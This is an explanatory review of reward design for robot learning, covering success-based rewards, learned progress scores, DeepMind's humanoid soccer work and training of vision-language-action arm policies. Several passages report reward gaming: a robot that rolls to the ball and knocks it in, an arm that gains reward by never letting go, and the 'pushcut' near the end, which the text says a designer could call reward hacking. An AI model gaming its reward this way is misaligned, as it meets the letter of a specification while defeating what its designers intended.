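The habits a robot copies from its human operator matter most when later training stays close to the copied policy. DSRL, one of the algorithms Tsao and colleagues used, leaves the original network unchanged and learns only which random input to feed it, so it can choose only among movements the network already produces. Another, residual reinforcement learning, adds a learned correction to each movement and can depart further from the demonstrations.

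A few demonstrations may also leave p too low. In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm started with 20 demonstrations of unscrewing a light bulb and putting it on the table. After an hour of training on a success signal alone, it succeeded in none of 20 tests.

### Reward from past successes and failures

Once a robot has some successes, it can use them to judge the steps of later episodes. Success visitation matching, the method of Tsao and colleagues, compares how often an action in a given situation occurred in successful and in failed episodes. The reward for a step is

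r = outcome + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

Here w⁺ is the frequency of that situation and action among the successes, w⁻ is its frequency among the failures, and λ is a weight. "Clip" limits the logarithm to between −β and β so that rare events cannot dominate.

Suppose the robot has 20 successful episodes and 80 failed ones. At one step, it approached the ball from behind in 15 of the successes (75%) and 16 of the failures (20%). The natural logarithm of 0.75/0.20 is 1.32, so with λ = 0.1 this approach gets a reward of 0.13. The robot approached from the side in the other 25% of successes and 80% of failures, so that approach gets a penalty of 0.12. The robot gets this feedback seconds before the shot.

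No two camera images are exactly alike, so counting does not work on a real robot. A classifier takes its place. It sees equal numbers of steps from successes and failures and estimates the probability f that a step came from a success, and f/(1 − f) then stands in for w⁺/w⁻. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the starting policy for some episodes and sort them into successes and failures.
2. Train the classifier on the two groups.
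3. Run a new episode and add it to the right group.
4. Update the classifier, then update the policy to raise the combined reward, and go back to step 3.

Tsao and colleagues proved that, with exact counts and a deterministic environment, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises success. Once success is out of reach, the robot can only enter situations that never occurred at that point in a successful episode, and each earns the minimum, −λβ. A successful path earns at least this minimum at every step, plus 1 for the success, so its total is always higher. The proof assumes that an action that worked once will work again. This may not be true with a rolling ball, and a lucky long shot would make its starting position look better than it is.

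In the simulated tasks with starting success rates of 1% to 55%, the method raised average success above 80% in all three kitchen scenes. On three other kitchen tasks it reached about 90%, while the alternatives, including the plain success signal, did not improve success. With π₀, the method needed roughly half as many steps as the plain signal to reach 90%. A real arm also succeeded more than 80% of the time at picking up a toy corn cob, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth, with each rate measured over 20 tests. Training on the success signal alone did not improve the arm's performance on the corn cob or drawer tasks.

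Failures were informative too. When the researchers mixed successes into the group of failures, leaving less contrast between the classifier's two groups, learning slowed down. In another test, where the policy started from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations available, the method did no better than an older imitation method that ignores the success signal, though both beat the plain success signal.

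In most of these experiments, the first successes came from the pretrained policy. The method also depends on correct labels, which a person supplied for the real arm. If a success detector labeled a failed episode as a success, the error would affect every step of that episode.

### Scoring progress from pictures

A model that has already learned to recognize progress can score steps before the robot's first success. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters to give each camera frame a progress score between 0 and 1. Most robot datasets consist of successes, so the team deliberately produced failures in a simulator, where a motion planner carried out each task in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place). They caused collisions by switching off the planner's collision avoidance, missed grasps by shifting the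 grasp point, and drops by twisting the arm while it carried the object. Automatic checks discarded episodes in which the intended failure did not happen, such as when a shifted grasp still caught the object.

The team's formula assigns the progress scores used as training labels, so nobody has to label frames by hand. The score rises through the phases and falls after a failure. With recordings from three other collections, the data came to 26,579 episodes. On test episodes, the model's score was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model in the comparison. Training without the failures raised the error to 0.131. Part of the model's lead comes from training on the same kind of labels as those in the test, since the formula defines "progress" in both. On recordings of real robots, the error was 0.259, about a quarter of the scale.

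The evidence that these scores help robots learn is weaker. Fang and colleagues used them with DSRL to improve π₀ on a real arm, which practised for about 20 episodes on one task and 10 on the other. The arm succeeded at stacking cups in 80% of tests with the scores and 60% without them, and at putting a ball in a basket in 70% with them and 40% without. Each policy had 10 tests, so these are differences of two and three successes, which could easily be chance. In simulation, with 500 tests per measurement, the team describes the results as competitive with or better than those from the plain success signal.

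How the progress scores are added to the reward also matters, because they are not in potential-based form. In the simulated experiments, the robot earns 1 for success plus a small share of each progress score, scaled so that the shares cannot total more than 1 over a full episode. Suppose an arm takes half the episode to carry a cup to its place, and its score rises evenly from 0 to 0.9, earning 0.225. If it then hovers there until time runs out, it earns another 0.45, for a total of 0.675. If it instead lets go, and this succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise drops the score to 0, its expected total is 0.225 + 0.40 = 0.625. Ignoring discounting, the arm earns more by never letting go. On the real arm, the team avoided this by subtracting 1 from the score at every step before completion, so that waiting never earns anything.

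### A potential learned from five demonstrations

Xu and colleagues kept the potential-based form and automated the search for the potential. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, so the reward depends on how these move relative to each other and not on colours or camera angle. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes a short program that turns the movements into a potential. An optimiser tunes the numbers in the program, and the language model revises it based on how well the potential rises during five demonstrations. This takes one to eight hours per task, before the robot starts to practise.

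A plain potential has a drawback on long tasks. Because the sum telescopes, an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends with a low potential and receives almost the same total as if it had never grasped the object. FLORA therefore also records the highest level of progress reached so far and gives each level its own lasting potential. Xu and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged for discounted tasks that go on indefinitely. When an episode really ends, keeping the best policy unchanged conflicts with rewarding partial progress. If the extra potential returns to zero at the end, an arm that drops the object again receives no more than one that never touched it. If it does not, the leftover bonus can favour policies that make progress without finishing.

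On a real arm, the team compared FLORA with a 0-or-1 success classifier and with ReWiND, a reward network trained on a large collection of robot recordings and the same demonstrations. In all three cases, the policy started with the same demonstrations. The table shows successes in 20 tests.

| Task and training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
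| Opening a box, 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg, 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The potential also worked for boxes the team had not used to build it. With the same reward program and 30 minutes of new training, the arm opened one new box in 18 of 20 tests and another in 17 of 20. When the team turned the camera by almost 45 degrees, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20.

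A potential learned only from successes can have flaws that are easy to miss. When the researchers replaced the program with a neural network, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with time in successful episodes. But the correlation between its ranking of successful, partly successful and random episodes and the simulator's ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A network can do well on the first measure by learning how late in the episode it is, which doesn't help it recognise a failure.

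FLORA's own potential is misleading when the robot has to undo some progress to succeed. If a peg jams, the arm has to pull it out partway and try another angle, but pulling it out lowers the potential and reduces the reward. The potential is similarly misleading when a task can be done in several orders, such as attaching the four legs of a table, but all the demonstrations used the same one. Where the potential-based guarantee applies, pulling the peg out is still part of the best policy. But the arm has to discover this while the helper reward discourages it, and may not do so in an hour of practice.

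## Learning soccer from goals scored

An untrained humanoid robot is very unlikely to score by luck, because it falls over before it reaches the ball. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a 51 cm humanoid at Google DeepMind to play one-on-one soccer, and tested in simulation how much help it needed to learn. When rewarded only for goals scored and conceded, the simulated robot never learned to get up from the ground, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. The version that played well on real robots had helper rewards and two skills learned beforehand.

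### The game and its rewards

The robot, a Robotis OP3, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. The pitch measured 5 by 4 metres, with goals 0.8 m wide and ramps along the edges that returned the ball to play. A neural network set a target angle for every joint 40 times a second, using the robot's joint angles and motion-sensor readings and the positions of the ball, the opponent and the goals. On the real pitch, 14 motion-capture cameras supplied these positions, so the robot did not have to find the ball with its own camera.

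All training took place in simulation. At each step the reward was a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | Weight when learning to score | Weight in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal scored (+1) | 1000 | 1000 |
| Goal conceded (−1) | 0 | 1000 |
| Forward speed in m/s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball in m/s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Upright posture (0 to 1) | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| On the ground, off the pitch or in the penalty area (−1) | None, but the episode ends | 0.5 |
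| Heading into an opponent less than 1 m away (penalty) | 1 | 1 |
| Torque at the knees (penalty) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A goal has 10,000 times the weight of forward speed, but discounting greatly reduces the value of a goal that is many seconds away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal 20 seconds (800 steps) away adds only 1000 × 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.3, to the return, while running forward at 0.57 m/s for that time adds about 5.7. The speed reward therefore has more influence on learning until the robot can score quickly. Without it, the robot did not learn to score at all, even against an opponent lying on the ground. Removing the reward for moving towards the ball slowed learning at first but led to slightly better scoring in the end.

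### Two skills merged into one policy

The researchers first trained two policies. One learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Both players started each episode standing, and the episode ended if the learner fell, so this policy never had to get up.

The other policy learned to get up, with help from a hand-written script. The researchers took three key poses from the robot's pre-programmed movements for getting up from the front and from the back. In training, the robot received a new target pose, somewhere between the key poses, every 1.5 seconds on average. Its reward depended on how closely its joint angles and torso tilt matched the target. The trained policy gets up when given the standing pose as a fixed target.

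A single new policy then learned the full game. Its training objective combined the return with a penalty for departing from the two skills:

(1 − λ) × predicted return − λ × difference from the skill

The new policy is compared with the scoring skill when the robot is upright and with the getting-up skill when it is not. The difference is zero when the policy and the skill choose every action with the same probability. The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. While the predicted return is below a preset threshold, λ rises towards 1 and the policy mostly copies the skill. Once the predicted return passes the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the policy learns from reward alone. It can then improve on both skills and find its own ways of switching between them.

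The three training runs covered 912 days of simulated play. They took 240 hours of computing, because many simulated robots practised in parallel.

### Playing against earlier copies

A robot can't learn to defend by playing an opponent that is lying on the ground, so for the full game Haarnoja and colleagues used self-play, in which the learner plays against copies of itself. They saved the policy at regular intervals and drew each opponent at random from the saved versions. The learner faced weak opponents at first and stronger ones as it improved, much as Asada and colleagues' robot started near the goal and then moved further away.

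The pool of opponents contained only the oldest quarter of the saved versions, plus an untrained player. When the researchers drew opponents from all saved versions, learning became unstable and the final policy was worse. With only the oldest quarter, the opponents improved more slowly.

Changes of opponent also cause a problem for the value function, because the same position is worth more against a weak player than a strong one. The researchers gave the value function a number identifying the current opponent. The policy did not receive this number, so it could also play against unfamiliar opponents.

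In a test of the effect of self-play, each policy played 100 matches against each of six fixed opponents. Policies trained by self-play did slightly better than those trained against the same six opponents.

### Why goals alone produced a rolling robot

The researchers then removed the pretrained skills and trained on the full game from scratch, once with reward only for goals scored and conceded, and once with the helper rewards as well. The robot trained only on goals rolled to the ball. The robot with helper rewards got up and stood still, and never learned to walk or score, although its rewards included ones for moving forward and towards the ball. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that learning to get up and to play soccer at the same time made exploration too difficult.

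In the full game, a robot starts lying on its front or back in two-thirds of episodes, and an untrained robot that starts upright soon falls, so almost all its early experience is on the ground. Getting up takes a coordinated series of movements, and a goal signal gives no reward for completing half of them. Random leg movements can shift a robot that is lying down, and occasionally they push the ball. Once a roll has led to a goal, the algorithm makes rolling more likely. Rolling is then a local optimum, meaning that each small change towards walking lowers the robot's return, so it would have to score less for a while to learn to walk.

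Asada and colleagues' 1996 wheeled robot learned from goals alone, but it could not fall over, and it chose among nine motor commands instead of setting 20 joint angles.

The rolling robot met the condition for its reward because the ball crossed the line. If the designers want the robot to walk, they have to specify that. In the full training method, they did so by giving no reward for scoring to a robot on the ground.

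The robot stood still because, until it could walk well, trying to walk would lose more reward through falls than it gained. Compared with standing, walking to the ball at 0.2 m/s earns an extra 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per time step. Each step on the ground loses 0.5, plus the 0.02 the robot would have earned for being upright. A fall that keeps it down for 2.5 seconds, or 100 steps, therefore loses 52. To recover that, the robot would have to walk for 52/0.03 ≈ 1,733 steps, or 43 seconds, without falling again, and an episode lasts at most 50 seconds. This calculation ignores discounting and goals, but a robot that is just starting to learn scores no goals.

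Training the skills separately avoids both problems. A robot learning to score loses only the rest of its episode when it falls, so it risks much less by trying to walk. A robot learning to get up earns a reward for each pose along the way. When the full game begins, the combined policy already gets up, walks and sometimes scores, so the reward for goals can improve its play.

### Against the scripted movements

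The OP3 comes with scripted movements for walking, turning, getting up and kicking. The researchers compared these with the learned policy on the real robot, usually over ten trials each.

| | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, kick from standing | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
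| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | Not possible | 2.77 m/s |

The learned policy kicked about as hard as the script from a standing position and 34% harder with a run-up. It found movements that would be hard to script, such as spinning on one corner of a foot. When walking, it leaned forward and pushed off from the edge of the foot, while the script kept the robot's weight over its feet.

These scripts are weak baselines because they are open-loop, meaning they play back a preset movement without using sensors to correct it. The walking script often veered off course, so the researchers added up the distance covered in each second instead of measuring the straight line from start to finish. The kicking script could not use a run-up because it gets no information about the ball's position. The researchers tuned the walking and turning scripts on the real robot, but the other two have no settings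 to tune. B-Human's walk, which waits for a signal from pressure sensors in the soles before starting the next step, would have been a stronger test of hand-written movement.

Haarnoja and colleagues also cite walking controllers like those top RoboCup teams use, which another group had optimised for a simulated OP3. These controllers reached a walking speed of 0.45 m/s and a turning speed of 2.01 rad/s, much closer to the learned policy's speeds, although the simulated motors were unrealistically powerful. The learned policy was also riskier. It fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, while the scripted robot fell in none of its ten.

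### From simulation to the real robot

The real robots used the policy from the simulator without further training. To prepare for this, the researchers first measured how a real motor responded to a test signal and adjusted the simulated motors to match. They then used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated robot and its surroundings so that the policy has to cope with a whole range of conditions. If ξ (xi) stands for one set of conditions, training maximises

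J(θ) = average over ξ of (expected return under ξ)

A policy that relies on one exact friction value may do very well under that value, but its average will be poor. At the start of each episode, the simulator picked new values for

- floor friction, between 0.5 and 1.0;
- errors in the joint angles, of up to 2.9°;
- the position and tilt of the motion sensor, by up to 5 mm and 2°;
- an extra weight of up to 0.5 kg, a seventh of the robot's own, at a random place on the torso;
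- a delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds before observations reached the policy.

The simulator also pushed the robot at a random point on its torso every one to three seconds. Without the varied conditions and the pushes in training, policies fell every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. The researchers varied only a few conditions, because too much variation can make a policy overly cautious.

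Two of the reward terms are there only to prevent problems on the real robot. Early policies broke its knee gears with hard steps and kicks, so the researchers added the torque penalty. Other policies made the robot lean so far forward that the real robot lost its balance, so they added the reward for an upright posture.

The researchers measured the remaining gap between simulation and reality by giving the robot ten seconds to get up and score. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation (70%) and in 29 of 50 on the real pitch (58%), where it got up and kicked the ball every time. With 50 attempts each, this difference could be due to chance, and the true drop may be much smaller or larger than 12 percentage points. In an early test of a policy that used the robot's own camera, the robot scored all ten penalty kicks in simulation and six of ten in reality.

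The policy was also very sensitive to the battery's charge, which limited play to 5 to 10 minutes at a time. The simulated motors always delivered the torque their controller commanded, but real motors weaken as the battery drains. The researchers did not vary motor strength during training, so the policy had never been trained with weak motors. The robots also played worse over time because their hip joints loosened, and the researchers had to service them regularly.

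Domain randomisation can only vary what the simulator models. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* reports an example with a larger humanoid, the Unitree G1. The researchers measured how the real ball bounced and rolled, and both results were within the ranges they had used in training. Even so, the average error in kick speed rose from 8% in simulation to 47% on the real robot, which kicked too hard. They suspect this is because the simulated ball is rigid, while a real ball deforms when kicked.

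### Goals and helper rewards in simulated soccer

*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* made an earlier comparison, using simulated players that could only accelerate and turn, so they could not fall. One group received only +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. The other received the detailed reward described above, for reaching the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal, minus 0.1 at each step.

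The detailed reward led to much higher success rates than rewarding only goals, whether players were alone on the pitch, one against one or two against two. The best players trained with it scored every time when playing alone. Learning only from goals is therefore slow even when balance is no problem.

However, the detailed version differed in more than its helper rewards. Its reward for a goal was a tenth of the maximum number of steps (60 for a 600-step episode) instead of 1. The 0.1 penalty per step may also have helped by itself, since Koenig and Simmons proved that penalizing every action can make a learner search systematically.

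DeepMind also trained teams of two in simulation before it worked with the small OP3 robot. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, used players with 56 joints and gave them more preparation than the OP3 later received. The players first learned to imitate 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. They then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Finally, a population of 16 players learned the full game over six weeks, while a penalty kept their behaviour close to what they had learned in the drills.

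In the full game, the players received rewards for goals and, to guide learning from step to step, for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the opponents' goal. Match results determined how much each reward counted, instead of the researchers setting the weights by hand. At intervals, the training program removed the player with the worst match results and added a copy of another player, with slightly altered weights. Weights that led to wins therefore spread through the population.

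Liu and colleagues also trained players without some of this help. Their results and those for the OP3 together cover all four combinations of skills and rewards:

| | Skills learned beforehand | No soccer skills learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and helper rewards | Both: got up, ran and scored | OP3: got up and stood still. Team players: rolled across the floor in two runs, and in a third fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
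| Goals only | Team players: scored, but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall | OP3: rolled to the ball and knocked it in |

Players trained without the drills still had the movements they had learned from human recordings, but these were not enough to make them run and kick. Players trained with the drills learned to score from goals alone, but they played very poorly overall.

The researchers also tried helper rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out over the pitch. Players trained with these extra rewards were generally worse than those trained without them, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Players learned to pass without being rewarded for it. During the first day of training both teammates chased the ball, but by the end one of them often ran upfield before the other passed.

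### Humanoid strikers since 2025

*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls the one-on-one work a milestone for humanoid sports. Most research since that work has moved to larger robots and single skills, especially kicking. None of the nine systems from late 2025 and 2026 described here learns from goals alone.

The simplest method, in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, uses no human movement data. A policy given the ball's exact position first learns to chase the ball and then to kick it. A second policy learns to copy the first from delayed and noisy observations, then trains further under limits that discourage jerky movements. None of the reward terms measures whether the ball goes into the goal.

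Other groups start from human kicks. In *RoboNaldo*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a robot imitate a single human kick, then rewarded it for hitting targets with a stationary ball, and finally added moving balls. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained general walking first and then added seven kicks, including sideways and backward ones. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also added shooting rewards after imitation.

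Two systems keep a human-designed division between layers. In *HierKick* (2026), a learned "coach" adjusts the robot's speed five times a second, and a pretrained controller carries out the movement 50 times a second. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network for play and another for getting up. A hand-written rule switches to the get-up network when the torso tilts by more than 25° or sinks too low for three frames in a row.

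| Work | What it has before it learns to shoot | Main reward terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* | A learned ball chase | Ball speed towards the goal, chasing the ball, keeping it in view; 19 terms for survival, posture and effort | Real robot: 66.7% success over five arrangements of ball and goal |
| *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* | Movements from 2.5 hours of human soccer | Match between the ball's velocity and the command, position behind the ball, alignment | Simulation: 97% of kicks and 90% of dribbles. Real robot: 70–95% of kicks in the right direction |
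| Zhong and colleagues | One human kick | Hit on the target, distance from it, ball speed, foot contact, imitation | Real robot: 81% of launched shots within 1 m of a target 3 m away |
| Syarubany and colleagues | General walking and seven human kicks | Ball's distance from the target, ball speed, foot contact, imitation, posture after the kick | Simulation, target 5 m away: 78% within 1 m for a forward kick trained alone, 32% on average for all seven in one policy |
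| *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* | Human kicks | Shooting and stabilisation terms | More accurate than training in a single stage |
| *HierKick* | A pretrained movement controller | Separate rewards for several stages of play | Earned more reward in training than a version without layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | A programmed stepping rhythm | Forward speed and closeness to the goal, minus tilt and effort | Simulation only: got up in 0.715 s on average |

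The success rates cannot be ranked against each other because the robots, distances and definitions of success differ. For example, Zhong and colleagues calculate accuracy only for the 124 of 136 attempts in which the robot launched the ball. Of all 136 attempts, about 74% ended within a metre of the target.

The remaining two systems, *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* and *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), also rely on human movement. Syarubany and colleagues compare ten humanoid soccer systems and class both as guided by recorded motion. *SkillX* uses a single policy to trap, dribble and shoot on a real robot.

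When the reward includes a success signal, that signal is one term among many. Syarubany and colleagues use about 50 reward terms for kicking. The term for the ball crossing the line has a weight of 1, compared with 20 for the ball's distance from the target and 10 for its speed. One balance term has the potential-based form described by Ng, Harada and Russell, so they could give it a large weight without changing which policy is best.

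A success signal is especially hard to use for kicking, because the foot touches the ball for only three to five steps of the simulation and the result comes much later. Zhong and colleagues therefore predict where the ball will cross the goal line as soon as the ball leaves the foot, and reward the robot for the predicted accuracy. To calculate the reward, they add the scores for contact and aim, add those for ball speed and force, and multiply the two sums. When they replaced this formula with one designed for pushing and lifting, which multiplies position by force, the share of shots within half a metre of the target fell from 28.8% to 2.5%.

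Robots don't always need human movement data to learn to kick. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* also trained a policy on the same rewards without this data, using PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. This policy succeeded in 94% of kicks and 95% of traps in simulation. Zhong and colleagues' PPO policy never touched a stationary ball, but they used different rewards and starting positions.

The policy without human data failed at dribbling every time. The error in the ball's speed was almost 100%, so the ball hardly moved. The formula for the largest dribbling reward may explain why. It gives 8 per step when the ball moves exactly as commanded and about 0.5 when the ball moves in the right direction at half the commanded speed. For a ball at rest it gives 8 × e⁻¹¹, or about 0.0001, and a gentle tap barely raises this. A robot that stands with the ball 40 cm in front of it can receive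 up to 2 per step from another term. Although the dribbling reward is defined at every step, it gives almost as little guidance as a goal signal until the robot gets the ball rolling.

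## Training robot arms from success labels

Goals are rare in robot soccer, so designers mostly add helper rewards. For robot arms, another approach has spread since 2025. Researchers start with a large policy that has learned from demonstrations and already succeeds some of the time, then let it practise with little more guidance than a success label on each episode.

### Vision-language-action models and the limits of imitation

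Many of these policies are vision-language-action models. These usually start as vision-language models, which have learned from pictures and text. Developers then train them on recordings from many robots and tasks so that they also output movements, and finally fine-tune them on demonstrations of the target task. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0.6, which has about 5 billion parameters. It receives an instruction such as "make me an espresso", images from several cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. It generates a text description of the next subtask, such as picking up the coffee cup, and then sets the joints and grippers 50 times a second.

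Physical Intelligence's announcement *π∗0.6* (2025) says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but very rarely every time. If a policy puts the gripper in slightly the wrong place, it faces a situation a little different from those in the demonstrations. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it further from anything it has learned. Even without this effect, a long task requires high reliability at every stage. A policy that gets each of 20 stages right 97% of the time completes the whole task 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). To reach 90%, it would need about 99.5% at each stage. Training only by imitation also does not reward a policy for working faster than the people it copies.

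Practice exposes the policy to the situations that its own mistakes create. But if it simply imitated its own attempts, it would learn to repeat those mistakes, so training needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. One precedent was DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025 that became much better at reasoning through rewards for correct final answers. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ten studies from 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, some using only the success signal and others adding estimates of progress.

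### Labelled practice with π∗0.6

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the technical paper on Physical Intelligence's model, describe a training cycle that they can repeat several times:

1. The policy learns the task from demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. People judge several aspects of each attempt and combine them into one label, success or failure. In some episodes an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, and shows it how to recover.
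3. A second, smaller network learns a value function from all the episodes so far.
4. A program uses the value function to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold.
5. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, this input always reads "Advantage: positive".

The success label determines the reward. Every step before the last gives −1. The last step gives 0 if the episode succeeded and −C if it failed, where C is a large number. The return from any point in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps left, and the value function learns to predict this. Without C, a robot that failed quickly could get a higher return than one that succeeded slowly. For example, dropping the cup after 500 steps would give −500, while making coffee in 3,000 steps would give −3,000.

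The mark in step 4 depends on the action's advantage, which compares what happened over the next 50 steps with what the value function predicted:

advantage = (rewards over 50 steps) + (value afterwards) − (value before)

Suppose the robot is reaching for the portafilter, the part of an espresso machine that holds the ground coffee, and the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. After a good grasp that takes 50 steps, it predicts 930, so the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, and the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot grasps the handle at a bad angle, it may fail much later, when it tries to fit the portafilter into the machine. A value function trained on such episodes might predict 1,400 steps right after the bad grasp. The advantage is then −50 − 1,400 + 1,000 = −450, which attributes the failure to the grasp rather than the later fitting.

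Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow. They always mark an expert's corrections as positive because they assume experts correct well.

Asking for positive actions changes the policy in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that in the recorded data the robot grasped the handle straight 30% of the time and at an angle 70% of the time, and that 80% of the straight grasps and 20% of the angled ones were positive. Among positive actions, the share of straight grasps is

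0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%

So a policy that has learned the data well will grasp straight 63% of the time when its input contains "positive". The researchers can strengthen this preference further, but found that strengthening it too much makes the movements aggressive. The method suits π∗0.6 because, unlike policy-gradient methods, it doesn't need the probability of a movement. That probability is hard to calculate for π∗0.6, which produces movements by gradually transforming random numbers, a technique called flow matching.

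The table compares the final policies with the same model after demonstrations but before practice.

| Task and time limit | Practice episodes | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour; success rate above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 without corrections, 287 with | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
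| Making a double espresso, 200 s | 414 without corrections, 429 with | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box, 600 s | Two rounds of 600 without corrections and 360 with | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |

Amin and colleagues report practice in episodes rather than hours. The 600 T-shirt episodes took at most 33 hours of robot time, excluding resets, if none ran past the time limit. The final policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, and in a chocolate factory it assembled 59 boxes for real packaging.

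The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for success labels, because nobody corrected the robot during that practice. Demonstrations had already taught the policy to fold, so it mostly learned to fold faster. In the other tasks, between a third and a half of the practice episodes included corrections, which are extra demonstrations of the situations the robot handled poorly. The gains in those tasks come from labels and corrections together, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

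The value function and the marks also mattered. On the T-shirt task, the researchers used the same practice data to train policies with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and with a method that imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. Neither did much better than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

A stricter success label can remove a particular fault. In one test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of practice, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels alone.

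### SimpleVLA-RL and the bare success signal

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives every action in an episode a reward of 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. It uses no corrections, value function or time penalty. The model, OpenVLA-OFT, chooses movements from 256 options, much as a language model chooses words, so their probabilities are easy to read off and a policy gradient works.

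The algorithm runs eight attempts from each starting situation and compares each attempt with the average of its group. It discards groups with only successes or only failures, and runs more until it has enough mixed groups. The researchers also made the policy choose more randomly during practice and loosened a limit on how far one update can raise an action's probability. On a set of long tasks, each of these three changes added 10 to 15 percentage points to the success rate.

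LIBERO and RoboTwin, in the table below, are collections of simulated tasks for robot arms.

| Test | Demonstrations per task | Imitation only | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Long, the 10 longest of these | 1 | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, 4 two-armed tasks | 50 | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks | 1,000 | 38.3% | 68.8% |
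| Real arms, 4 tasks | 1,000, all simulated | 17.5% | 38.5% |

A policy that practised after a single demonstration per task reached a higher success rate on LIBERO than one that imitated 50 demonstrations. It learned a rough version of the task from the demonstration, and practice with the success signal made it reliable. This saved human effort but required a great deal of simulation. Each update used 64 starting situations with eight attempts each, and the published training curves run to 300 updates, or about 150,000 episodes, which is more than a real arm could practise in a reasonable time.

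The real arms used policies that had practised only in simulation. This practice raised their success rate in 50 trials from 38% to 70% for stacking bowls and from zero to 14% for picking up a bottle. The arms still failed in most attempts overall.

### The pushcut

In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After practice, the policy instead pushed the can across the table to the pot. It did the same when the task was to place one object to the right of another. Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut.

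The researchers attribute the pushing to the reward. The policy received a reward of 1 if the can ended up in the right place, whether it was pushed or carried, so training could settle on whichever method worked more often. An extra reward for grasping would have discouraged pushing, and a policy trained only to imitate would have been unlikely to try it. The demonstrations still supplied the starting behaviour, and the model had earlier been trained on data from other robots, so pushing may not have been entirely new to it.

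Whether the pushcut (pushing the can instead of carrying it) is an improvement depends on what the designer cares about. If only the can's final position matters, the robot has found a simpler method. If the can is open and full, or something fragile is in the way, pushing may be much worse than carrying, yet the success test gives both methods the same score. A designer who wanted the robot to lift the can would call pushing it reward hacking. Because the success signal doesn't specify a method, the robot can find better ones than the demonstrators used, but nothing makes it keep any precautions they took without stating them.

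### Staying within what the policy can already do

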